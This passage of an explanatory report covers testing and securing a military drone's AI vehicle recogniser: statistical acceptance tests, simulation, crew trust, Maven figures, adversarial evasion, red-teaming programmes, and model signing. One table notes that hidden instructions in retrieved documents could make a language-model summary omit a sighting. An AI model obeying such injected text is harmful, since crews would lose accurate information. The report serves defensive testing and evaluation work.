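The 95% means that a recogniser with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the recogniser is good enough.

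Good systems can easily fail such a test. A recogniser that misses 0.5% of convoys, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 passes without a failure. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 passes. They have to decide this before the test starts, because extending a test after a failure until the results look acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

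The 90% recall requirement needs a different calculation, since the recogniser will miss some vehicles. If it finds 368 of 400, its score is 92%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is about 89.5%, so the testers haven't quite shown that it meets the requirement. If it finds 920 of 1,000, the score is the same but the limit rises to about 90.5%, which is enough.

### Why more trials may not help

These calculations assume that each trial provides new information. Suppose the testers make 300 passes in ten days, with 30 passes each day over the same parked convoy. The vehicles, ground and weather barely change within a day, so if the recogniser finds the convoy once, it will probably find it again. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

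n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of passes, m is the number per day, and ρ measures how similar the results within a day are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 passes are worth about 19 independent ones. If all of them succeed, they support only a failure rate below about 15%.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to assume a value or avoid the problem by testing with many different convoys, in many places and on many days.

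The trials must also resemble the missions. Suppose all 299 passes take place in summer and the recogniser finds every convoy, but a fifth of real missions take place in snow, where it misses 10% of convoys. Even if it never fails in other conditions, its overall failure rate on missions is 2%, double the limit. Running 2,995 summer passes wouldn't reveal this.

The department suggests in its guidebook that testers may need to concentrate on unusual cases and on conditions with little training data. Testers find more faults this way, but the overall score no longer estimates how often the system will fail in use. If the drone's testers made half of their passes in snow, they would measure a failure rate of about 5%, and they would have to weight the results by the share of missions in snow to recover the overall rate of 2%. An enemy who learned of the weakness might also wait for snow before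 moving convoys, a risk that adversarial testing covers.

### From the model to the complete drone

In operational testing, the manual puts the emphasis on the model as part of the whole system. Faults are easier to trace if testers add one part at a time, however. The department advises in its guidebook that the model should complete its stand-alone tests, and the rest of the system should be stable, before engineers connect them. Testers then repeat their measurements at each step of the integration. For the drone, the results might look like this:

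| Stage | What is new | Enemy vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's computer | Nothing | 93% |
| Converted model on the drone's processor | Compression of the model | 92% |
| Processor connected to the drone's camera | Differences in colour and focus | 91% |
| Drone in flight | Vibration, haze and movement | 87% |

The largest loss occurs in flight, so the engineers should look at the camera mount before they retrain the model. Retraining would mean starting the stand-alone tests again. If the testers had measured only the first and last stages, they would have known that recall fell by six points but not why.

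Recall doesn't reflect every integration fault. A correct alert may be useless if it appears six seconds late, because the vehicle has already left the screen. Small hardware changes could also make an AI component less effective, and the department's guidebook gives a dirty camera lens and a new lightweight component as examples.

Some contracts don't let the government run the model by itself, so testers have to work with the complete system. The guidebook recommends tests for faults typical of machine learning, such as large changes in output after small changes in input. For example, testers could fly the drone past the same vehicle at slightly different heights and see whether the alert disappears.

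### Whether the simulation is right

Flying 2,995 passes is expensive, and some conditions are too dangerous or rare to create on purpose. The manual therefore allows testers to supplement *live* tests, which use real people and equipment, with *virtual* tests, which put real people in simulators, and *constructive* simulations, in which software also simulates the people. The department's guidebook cites a Defense Science Board study that recommended running thousands of simulated cases and then checking difficult ones in the real world.

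Testers must validate the simulation for the purpose before relying on it. They can rely on it more if it predicts which vehicles the recogniser misses, and matching only the number of misses is not enough. Suppose they film 100 vehicles, recreate each scene in the simulator, and find that the recogniser misses ten vehicles in the footage and ten in the simulation. If only one vehicle is on both lists, the simulator has predicted which vehicles are missed no better than chance, since two random lists of ten out of 100 would share one on average.

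The simulator should run the drone's actual software on the intended processor. The department warns that anything else could miss important failures. This requires the government to have rights to the software and people who know how to use it. If the simulator delivers each image instantly but the real camera takes a tenth of a second, the recogniser may behave differently in simulation than on the drone. Since detailed simulations are slow, one option is to use a few of them to check a simpler simulation that can run many more cases.

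A more basic limit of simulation is that testers want it most for conditions where they have no live data to check it against. The guidebook acknowledges that existing methods can't validate a simulation for those conditions if the system's behaviour may change abruptly. A million simulated passes through a snowstorm would estimate the failure rate in the simulator very precisely, but if the simulated snow were wrong, the estimate would be wrong too, and more passes wouldn't correct it.

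### Testing the crew and the recogniser together

The operator is supposed to check every alert, so operational testers need to know how well operators do this. At ten seconds each, the 1,089 alerts from the flight over 100,000 objects would take about three hours to check. If the flight lasts two hours, the operator must rush the checks or skip some.

An operator who checks alerts can remove false ones but can't recover vehicles that the recogniser missed, and can lower recall by rejecting correct alerts. Suppose the operator accepts 95% of correct alerts and rejects 90% of false ones. About 86 of the 90 correct alerts remain, along with 100 of the 999 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 46%, but the operator and recogniser together find only 86% of enemy vehicles, even though the recogniser alone still meets its 90% requirement. The operator could find some of the missed vehicles by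 watching the video, if checking alerts leaves enough time.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, is a well-documented risk, according to a 2026 War on the Rocks article mainly about generative AI. Testers can measure it in the drone's crew by inserting, say, 50 false alerts and suppressing 20 correct ones. They then count how many of the false alerts the crew rejects and how many of the vehicles with suppressed alerts it finds. Crews should know that such tests happen but not when.

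The exercise needs a realistic mix of objects. If testers include many enemy vehicles to save time, most alerts will be correct, and crews will have good reason to trust them. On a real flight where only 8% of alerts are correct, the same crews might start to dismiss them without looking.

The guidebook summarises advice on these tests from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which recommends measuring operators' workload in normal and abnormal conditions and comparing their trust in the system with its actual performance. Questionnaires aren't enough to measure situational awareness, because people may not realise what they have missed. Participants should be ordinary crews rather than engineers or specially chosen "golden" crews. CDAO also advises continuing to evaluate operators after the system is fielded, since people often become less engaged as AI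 takes over their tasks, and an operator who is alert in a one-week trial may be much less careful after six months.

These methods are still developing. CDAO found no ready-made way to measure how a system's explanations affect its users. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so it probably doesn't cover the recogniser.

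A useful test compares the crew alone, the recogniser alone, and the two together on similar scenes. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps appears to have done this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, O'Callaghan, of the corps, said AI alone achieved 44% precision and people alone about 85%. When the AI showed people where to look, the result exceeded 95%. This suggests a weak recogniser can still help a good analyst. However, the figures come from an official's description of a test, with no sample size, and it isn't clear that the 95% measures the same thing as the other two.

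The benefit also depends on people having time to check. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System can process 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before it included large language models. That is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spends on each target, but Manson believes the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Testers could test this by running the same exercise at several speeds and recording the speed at which crews start to miss planted errors.

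### The Maven accuracy figures

The best-known public figures on military image recognition come from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. In tests reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The figures appear to come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024, and no official test report behind them seems to be public.

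Without such a report, the figures are hard to interpret. War on the Rocks calls the 60% "accuracy", but "correctly identified" could also mean recall. If it does, readers also need the false-positive rate to know how many alerts were wrong. If it means accuracy and few of the objects were targets, a system that never gave an alert might have scored higher. The result probably also depended on where the test images came from, because Maven's training data emphasised deserts and the system did worse elsewhere.

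The 60% and O'Callaghan's 44% may come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The corps was also not a fully independent tester, because its soldiers, who knew the Maven Smart System well, had helped to shape it. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the corps had used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop the system with technology companies.

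The 2024 figures describe an earlier version of Maven and are poor evidence of how well it works today. In 2026, War on the Rocks called them the most recent public test data and concluded that nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. No newer accuracy figures appear to have become public since.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government and industry now share more information about Maven than ever, including video demonstrations. A demonstration can show what the software does but not how often it is wrong. More people are also using Maven, which the Marine Corps made available to all its commands in October 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

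In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. In one of his cases, a 2019 American raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

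A recall test on vehicles would count that detection as a success because there was a vehicle on the road, but it wouldn't measure whether anyone correctly judged who was inside. An operational test could measure that judgment by including civilian vehicles near a simulated raid and recording what the commander decides after each alert.

A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction doesn't show that Maven caused it, since a change in the number or type of strikes could have the same effect. Outsiders can't easily separate these explanations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified.

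## Testing robustness to changed conditions and deliberate deception

A performance test measures how well the recogniser works in the conditions testers chose, but those conditions will change once the drone is in service. Weather, terrain and worn sensors cause natural distribution shift. Enemies sometimes also use *evasion*, deliberately altering an object or image so that a trained model misjudges it.

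Changed conditions and deliberate deception need separate tests because an opponent looks for the worst case, which chance rarely produces. Suppose 2% of enemy vehicles carry a roof load that breaks up their outline, and the recogniser finds 30% of those and 92% of the rest. Its overall recall is 90.8%, so it passes. If the enemy learns of the weakness and puts a load on every vehicle, recall falls to 30%.

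Some changes belong in tests of both changed conditions and deliberate deception. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that a model on a fighter aircraft no longer detects them. The vegetation is natural, but the enemy placed it there deliberately. Testers who had tried only vehicles parked under trees might have missed the problem.

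### A test for changed conditions

Testers first list what could vary within the approved operating conditions and slightly beyond them. The National Academies committee suggests varying the weather, background, noise and objects in view, and compares this to stress-testing hardware to find its performance limits. For the drone, the list might include haze, low sun, mud on vehicles and a replacement camera.

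They then set several levels of severity for each change, in units that a crew can check before a flight. "Heavy haze" means different things to different people, but visibility in kilometres doesn't. The results might look like this:

| Visibility | Enemy vehicles found | Other objects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 92% | 0.8% |
| 5 km | 91% | 0.9% |
| 2 km | 84% | 1.7% |
| 1 km | 58% | 4.2% |

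On these figures, the force could approve the recogniser for visibility of 5 km or more. A commander can still use the last two rows, which show that the recogniser misses some vehicles at 2 km visibility and a large share of them at 1 km.

The force should set two pass marks before anyone sees the results, one for the average and one for the worst group. It might require 90% recall overall and at least 80% in every combination of terrain and season. Requiring 90% in every group would mostly fail recognisers through bad luck. If the recogniser's true recall were 92% in all 12 groups and testers used 100 vehicles in each, at least one group would score below 90% about nine times in ten.

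Adding haze to existing images by computer is cheap, and it isolates the effect of haze because nothing else in the picture changes. As with any simulation, testers should check a few haze levels against real flights. They can then use the software to decide which real conditions to test in flight.

A warning from the recogniser that conditions were unfamiliar would help the crew, but the National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot do this robustly. A developer who offers such a warning should therefore have to show how often it appears in, say, a sandstorm and how often on an ordinary day.

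### A test against an opponent

An evasion test needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the enemy wants, can do and knows. The enemy might want to hide real vehicles or to fill the operator's screen with decoys. It can paint, cover or rearrange objects on the ground, but presumably can't edit the images inside the drone. It might know nothing about the recogniser, have a similar model, or have captured a drone with the recogniser's weights on board.

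In this test, severity means how much effort the opponent puts in. Testers could allow ten minutes and a sheet of netting per vehicle at the lowest level, and a day in a workshop at the highest. They also need to compare any specially designed pattern with a plain covering of the same size. If the pattern cuts recall to 50% but a plain tarpaulin cuts it to 45%, the pattern adds nothing, and the recogniser simply performs poorly on covered vehicles.

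Testers should then count the vehicles that at least one disguise can hide. Suppose they try three disguises on each of 100 vehicles that the recogniser finds when undisguised. The recogniser finds 85 with the first disguise, 80 with the second and 90 with the third, so the worst single result is 80%. But if each disguise hid different vehicles, an enemy who chose the best one for each vehicle would hide 15 + 20 + 10 = 45, and the recogniser would find only 55%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring this way, taking the best attack for each image before averaging. A real enemy might not know which disguise suits which vehicle, so 55% is a cautious figure for those three disguises.

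Checking alerts can't reveal a hidden vehicle, so a crew should watch the video for part of the test. The National Academies committee found that the effect of such attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

### Why known attacks are not enough

Resisting 299 disguises in tests doesn't justify as much confidence in a recogniser as finding 299 convoys in a row. The confidence calculation assumes that the trials resemble the missions, but an enemy will look for a disguise that the developer hasn't prepared for rather than choose one at random from the testers' list.

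Research on defences has repeatedly run into this problem. In the most studied attacks, an attacker who has the model works out which small changes to an image increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats the process. Defenders then add something to the model that stops this from working, but blocking one search method may leave the underlying weakness in place.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed against a finished defence by an attacker who fully understands how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences that had passed review at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues still cut the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published claims, in most cases to the level of a model with no defence.

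One of the thirteen defences made the model's output change erratically after tiny changes to the image, so that an attacker could not follow the slope of the error to find a way to fool it. The model was no harder to fool for an attacker who searched another way. The successful attacks on the thirteen defences were simpler than those in the original evaluations and used well-known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the designers had tools good enough to find the flaws but had not adapted them to each defence. No single attack worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues do not think this adaptation can be automated.

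*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns language models, observes that many academic evaluations still use fixed attacks that take no account of the defence. For the drone, the test agency should give its attackers the recogniser, the details of any defence and enough time to study both. It should report how many people worked for how long, because a week of failed attempts by two novices is weak evidence of robustness. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the attackers have to start again.

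It is best to run the test twice, with and without access to the model's weights, and report both results. The difference between them shows how much the force relies on keeping the weights secret. One objection is that testing with access is unfair because a real enemy would rarely have the weights. The National Academies committee partly agrees, as it considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against a well-protected system. But it adds that an attack built on one model may also work on another, so an enemy could practise on a public model.

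Hardening the recogniser also has a price. In *adversarial training*, the developer adds deceptive examples to the training data with correct labels, and the committee found that gains in robustness often seem to reduce ordinary performance. Suppose hardening raises recall on disguised vehicles from 50% to 75% but lowers it on undisguised ones from 92% to 88%. If q is the share of vehicles in disguise, the hardened version finds more when

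0.75q + 0.88(1 − q) > 0.50q + 0.92(1 − q), that is, when q > 0.14.

The hardened version would fail the 90% requirement on ordinary vehicles, but a commander should prefer it if the enemy disguises a fifth of its vehicles. The requirement therefore needs to include the expected share of disguised vehicles. That share can change, because an enemy has more reason to disguise vehicles when disguises work.

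### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Certified defences exist against evasion as well as poisoning. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee that holds for any classifier, however large.

The method replaces the recogniser's single answer with a vote. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the recogniser on all of them and returns the most common answer. In symbols, if f is the original recogniser, the smoothed version g is

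g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here x is the image, ε is the noise, and σ is the noise's standard deviation on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The guarantee concerns the *L2 length* of a change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With two classes, if f gives the winning answer on noisy copies with a probability of at least p, then g's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

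R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still falls where it did before. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change of length d can at worst reduce the winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half, and the winner keeps its majority, as long as d is less than R.

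If the noise level is 0.5 and at least 99% of noisy copies of an image are classified as "enemy vehicle", the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. No change to the image shorter than that can switch the smoothed recogniser's output to "other", whatever method the attacker uses.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over all of them could alter each by 1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three-quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too small for anyone to see.

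If a painted panel covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their 7,500 colour values by half the scale, the change has a length of 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, about 37 times the certified radius. The guarantee would cover a change of that strength to one pixel but not to two. Raising the noise doesn't help much. Certifying a length of 43 at the same probability would take a noise level of about 19, many times the full range from black to white, which would make any vehicle unrecognisable.

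The guarantee therefore protects against faint changes to the image file, but not against most physical deception. The drone's enemy probably can't make faint changes to the file without breaking into the system, but can easily cover a vehicle, which changes the image a great deal.

Like the certified defence against poisoning, smoothing can certify a wrong answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this by making changes that exceed the certified radius but are still hard to see. The altered image then receives its own certificate.

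Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it by sampling. To support p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence, the recogniser must give the same answer on 299 noisy copies of the input. Checking 100,000 objects this way on a two-hour flight would require running the recogniser more than 4,000 times a second.

Accuracy also falls. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' model with a noise level of 0.5 was right on 57% of ordinary images, but it was both right and certified to a radius of 1.0 on 37%, and to a radius of 2.0 on 19%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.5 from 49% to 56% by adding adversarial training. These figures are old, and a recogniser with two classes has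 an easier task, but better training would not reduce how much a painted panel changes an image.

### GARD, SABER and tests in the physical world

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on the deception of AI systems. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and the programme sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. It planned to measure them using realistic scenarios instead of simple scores.

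GARD's main public products are tools, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which gives developers standard attacks and defences to try on their own models. Armory, a test platform partly built on the Toolbox, lets evaluators run the same attack scenario against different defences. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, the programme's manager, Bruce Draper, says he doesn't think one defence can be "perfect forever", and hopes a shared toolkit will spread new defences quickly after each new attack. The drone's testers could use these tools to rule out known weaknesses with little effort before their own attackers begin.

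GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, received some of its tools. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, DARPA official Matt Turek says the programme built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical attacks. No published data appear to show how well these defences protect a military system.

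The programme did produce a physical test. *APRICOT* (2019) describes more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The researchers designed 60 patches to fool three common object detectors, and found that software could flag the patches effectively, even when trained only on ordinary images. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later used the photographs to test a defence that finds and removes patches. It used 6 patches for development and the other 54 for testing, so the defence was tested only on patches that had not been used to develop it.

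This is a good test of known patches in real light, but it can't test adaptive attacks because the printed patches predate the newer defence. The photographs also show street scenes, where a patch appears larger and clearer than it would from a drone. More recent public tests of physical disguises against military recognisers are hard to find.

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to fill that gap. DARPA's *SABER* page acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The danger to the drone may be smaller than laboratory results suggest, but the force has no field evidence that it is.

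SABER is building a *red team*, a group that plays the opponent, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month programme in four stages, with repeated exercises so that the team can improve its methods. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. It covers models that classify or detect things, like the recogniser, but not language models.

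BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. No results appear to be public as of October 2026. If the planning stage began in February, the first nine months of exercises would end around March 2027, so the drone's testers can't delay their work until then.

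### Standards for robustness

The main international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview. The second, from 2023, describes how to use *formal methods*, which prove properties of a model mathematically. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025, so a programme office should check its status before citing it in a contract.

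The published parts give testers common terms for describing an assessment, but they don't specify how robust a vehicle recogniser must be. The Department of Defense treats formal methods as a complement to physical testing. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact proofs had not scaled beyond moderately sized networks. A supplier who claims to have used Part 2 should therefore state which property it proved and for which part of the model.

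General standards can't easily go further, because robustness depends on what has to stay constant and what changes. A claim that a recogniser is robust is testable only if it specifies both, as in "recall stays above 80% when visibility falls to 2 km". The British principles for military AI require a system to perform "within acceptable performance parameters". *Measuring Robustness*, a guidance card on applying the principles, asks how to decide whether a system is "suitably" robust, so someone in the programme has to supply the numbers.

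### Which properties can anyone measure?

Robustness is one of 45 numbered properties in an annex to the European white paper, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025). The agency wants buyers to use such properties as metrics when they test a system and judge the remaining risk. For 14 of them, the entry under "metrics" is "None". The rest vary a great deal:

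| Property | Measure in the annex | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) | Calculate it |
| Resilience | Mean time to recovery | Calculate it |
| Accuracy | Accuracy formula and table of right and wrong answers | Calculate it, though it can mislead when targets are rare |
| Reliability | Five tests: familiar data, slightly different data, spotting unfamiliar data, confidence estimates, resistance to attack | Run them after choosing the data and pass marks |
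| Robustness | Measure delays, errors and deviations; introduce errors; simulate attacks | Design a test almost from nothing |
| Predictability, autonomy, AI self-protection | None | Define the property again in testable terms |

The most objective measures come from ordinary engineering. If the recogniser runs for 50 hours on average before it fails and takes 2 hours to restore, its availability is 50 / 52, or 96%. Two laboratories would get the same answer from the same log. But availability doesn't measure accuracy, so a recogniser that never fails but misses every vehicle still has an availability of 100%.

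The annex defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no camera-based system could do in thick fog. A contract that used this wording would contain a requirement that every product fails or that nobody enforces.

A named formula may also measure the wrong thing. The annex recommends the Population Stability Index for measuring stability, which includes giving the same answers after small changes to the input. The index compares how often values fall into each range in two sets of data. If a slight blur made the recogniser miss ten tanks and flag ten tractors with the scores those tanks had received, the totals in each range would not change, and the index would show perfect stability. Comparing the answers image by image would reveal all twenty changes.

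The annex lists measures that experts or governments have not necessarily agreed on. It cites a software vendor's blog for its transparency score. McCormack (2024), a review of ways to score trustworthy AI, cites an earlier survey that found no specified criteria for assessing it in the literature. The white paper notes that most work on standards is not specific to defence and is still limited to supervised learning.

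A programme office can still use the list to find questions it has forgotten to ask. "Predictability" has no metric, but the drone's crews could watch 50 clips, guess which vehicles the recogniser will flag, and compare their guesses with its alerts. The official would then sign off on a result from a stated task instead of a word each supplier can define for itself.

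## Protecting the model, its data and its updates

The recogniser's test results stop being useful if somebody changes its weights or software before the drone takes off. An enemy who only copies the weights can still try disguises on the copy until one works.

Security engineers sort such harms into three kinds. A loss of *confidentiality* means someone learns what they shouldn't, a loss of *integrity* means someone changes what they shouldn't, and a loss of *availability* means the system doesn't work when the crew needs it.

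### What needs protecting at each stage

In its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) groups threats by the stages of a system's life, from design to monitoring in service. A similar list for the drone might look like this:

| Stage | What to protect | Main harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training pipeline, meaning the programs and computers that turn images into weights | Integrity: an intruder changes the training program to plant a backdoor | A separate account for each program, with access only to the files it needs |
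| Development | Labels | Integrity: someone marks enemy vehicles as "other" | Signed label files that labellers can't edit after review |
| Development | Third-party libraries | Integrity: malicious code arrives in an image-processing library | A fixed list of approved versions and a scan before each build |
| All stages | Weights | Confidentiality: theft. Integrity: substitution | Encryption against theft, signatures against substitution |
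| Delivery | Update channel | Integrity: a false update. Availability: a blocked one | A signature check on the drone itself |
| Use | Sensors | Availability: a laser blinds the camera, or decoys flood the screen with alerts | A camera self-test and an alarm when the alert rate jumps |
| Use | Prompts and retrieved documents, if a language model summarises the alerts | Integrity: hidden instructions in a document make the summary omit a sighting | Approved sources only, with the original alerts still on screen |
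| Loss | The drone, if an enemy captures it | Confidentiality: weights, keys and stored images | Encryption keys that vanish when the power goes off |

Protecting one property can damage another. A drone that rejects any doubtful file protects integrity, but it could leave the crew without a recogniser if a download is damaged. The force should decide in advance what the drone does after rejecting a file. It might keep the previous model, or fly without alerts while the crew searches by eye.

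### Signing the model and checking it on the drone

A developer can sign a model in the same way as a data manifest, but signing only the weights file does not protect the other files the model relies on. The recogniser's alerts also depend on a threshold in a settings file. An intruder who raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 could silence most alerts without changing the weights. The developer should therefore sign a package containing the weights, the settings, the program that prepares each image and a version number.

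The package should store the weights in a format that holds only numbers, because some common model formats can also carry program code, which may run as soon as a computer opens the file. The computer should check the signature before opening the file.

If a technician's laptop verifies the package and then copies it to the drone, malware on the laptop can swap the file in between. In *verified loading*, the drone itself checks the signature each time it loads the model, and refuses to run a model that fails. An intruder might replace the checking program instead, so the drone has to verify that too. A chip in the drone holds a public key that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to verify the start-up program, which verifies the operating system, which verifies the program that loads the model.

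As with a signed dataset, a valid signature shows only that the package is unchanged, not that the model is any good.

### Who may sign

Whoever holds the signing key can make any model look approved. The DoD guide's controls for models include separated duties, so that the engineer who trains a model can't also approve it, and dual authorization, which requires two people to agree to a change.

Suppose the programme has three signing keys and the drone accepts only packages with signatures from two of them. If an enemy has a 2% chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent, its chance of getting at least two is

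3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

The programme can also lose one key and still issue updates. But thefts of the keys would not be independent if all three were on the same network.

A second signature adds little if the second signer approves whatever the first one sends. The most useful thing for the second signer to check is the test report. If the testers record the hash of the package they tested, the second signer can compare it with the hash of the package awaiting signature. A mismatch means the testers did not test this version.

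### Keeping the weights secret

Encrypting the weights protects them on a stolen laptop or memory card. It protects them less on a captured drone, which must hold the key to decrypt and use them. The ground crew could load the key before each flight into memory that is erased when the power fails. An enemy who picked up the wreck would then find only encrypted weights, though a drone that landed intact with its power on would still hold the key. A brief power cut in flight would also erase the key, leaving the crew without the recogniser until the drone landed.

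An enemy may be able to copy a model without obtaining its file. In *model extraction*, an attacker submits many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The DoD guide lists this threat along with attempts to work out whether a particular item was in the training data. Such an attempt could reveal that the force had photographed a certain base.

The usual defences are to limit who can query the model and how often, and to return as little information as possible. A label such as "enemy vehicle" reveals less than a confidence score such as 0.83, which an attacker can compare across queries to see whether each small change to a disguise is helping.

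If a useful copy took a million queries, a limit of 1,000 a day on the developer's test server would stretch the attack to almost three years. An enemy who captured a working drone would face no such limit and, by showing its camera 30 new pictures a second, could collect a million answers in a little over nine hours. The force should therefore assume that losing a working drone means losing the model, and should know how soon it could field a different model.

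### Returning safely to an earlier version

If a new model turns out to be faulty, the force will want to restore the old one quickly. But old packages keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who knew of a weakness in version 5 could also try to reinstall that version on a drone running version 7.

The DoD guide recommends that programmes consider both keeping previous configurations and removing previous software versions. A programme can satisfy the purpose of both controls, although they seem to conflict. For example, the drone normally rejects any package with a lower version number than its current one. It accepts an older package only with a new signed order that names the version and expires soon. The programme office keeps version 6 ready as a fallback and permanently bars version 5.

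The drone has to go back to the whole earlier package, because old weights may not work with a new image-preparation program. The earlier version's limits on operating conditions also apply again. If version 6 found only 60% of vehicles in snow and version 7 added snow scenes, a crew that returns to version 6 in January needs to know its detection rate in snow.

### Following an update from the training centre to the drone

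Suppose the developer has retrained the recogniser on new winter images and wants to send the result to a squadron.

| Where | Check | How a failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Training centre | A program compares the images and labels with the signed manifest | Training doesn't start |
| Conversion for the drone's processor | Testers repeat their measurements on the converted model | Recall falls, say from 93% to 85% |
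| Signing | Two people compare the package's hash with the one in the test report | The hashes differ and nobody signs |
| Arrival at the base | The ground station verifies the signatures | An error message, most often because of a damaged download |
| Loading on the drone | The drone verifies the signatures and version number | The drone keeps its old model and reports a refusal |
| First start | The recogniser scores 20 stored images, and a program compares the scores with recorded ones | One or more scores are wrong |
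| First flights | The crew compares the number of alerts with the number expected | A sudden rise or fall |

The developer should sign the model after converting it, because conversion produces a new file with a new hash, and a signature on the original doesn't cover the file used in flight. The developer should also record which original the converted file came from.

The 20 stored images would expose a faulty processor or the wrong image-preparation program, but they would expose a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger.

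The number of drones that reject an update helps to locate the cause. If only one drone rejects it, that drone's hardware or copy of the file is probably at fault. If every drone rejects it, someone may have signed it with an expired key or tampered with the package before it reached the base. The hardest case to diagnose is an update that passes every check and then produces fewer alerts. The enemy may have moved its vehicles, or the approved model may be bad. A signature cannot show which, so the crew would need to check some of the video for vehicles that the recogniser missed.

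If the developer rents computers for training, somebody else controls the first stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted an analysis of AI data centre security, SP 800-239. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, but puts more emphasis on the operator's duties. The draft is voluntary for private firms, and NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The programme office would still need contract terms that let it see the operator's access records.

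### The Pentagon's tailoring guide

The DoD guide applies to AI systems that the department operates, or that a contractor operates for it, including weapons and devices that run a model on board. It is advisory, and each programme chooses which of its controls to use. The department still listed the guide in its online library in July 2026. The second version mainly added controls for the model itself, separate from those for the computers that host it.

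Some of its advice has no close equivalent in ordinary software security:

- After administrators fix a weakness in the computers that run a model, engineers retest the model, because the fix may have changed how well it works.
- The programme defines the conditions for retraining before the system enters service. It also decides when the model stops learning, since a model that keeps learning in the field gives attackers another way in.
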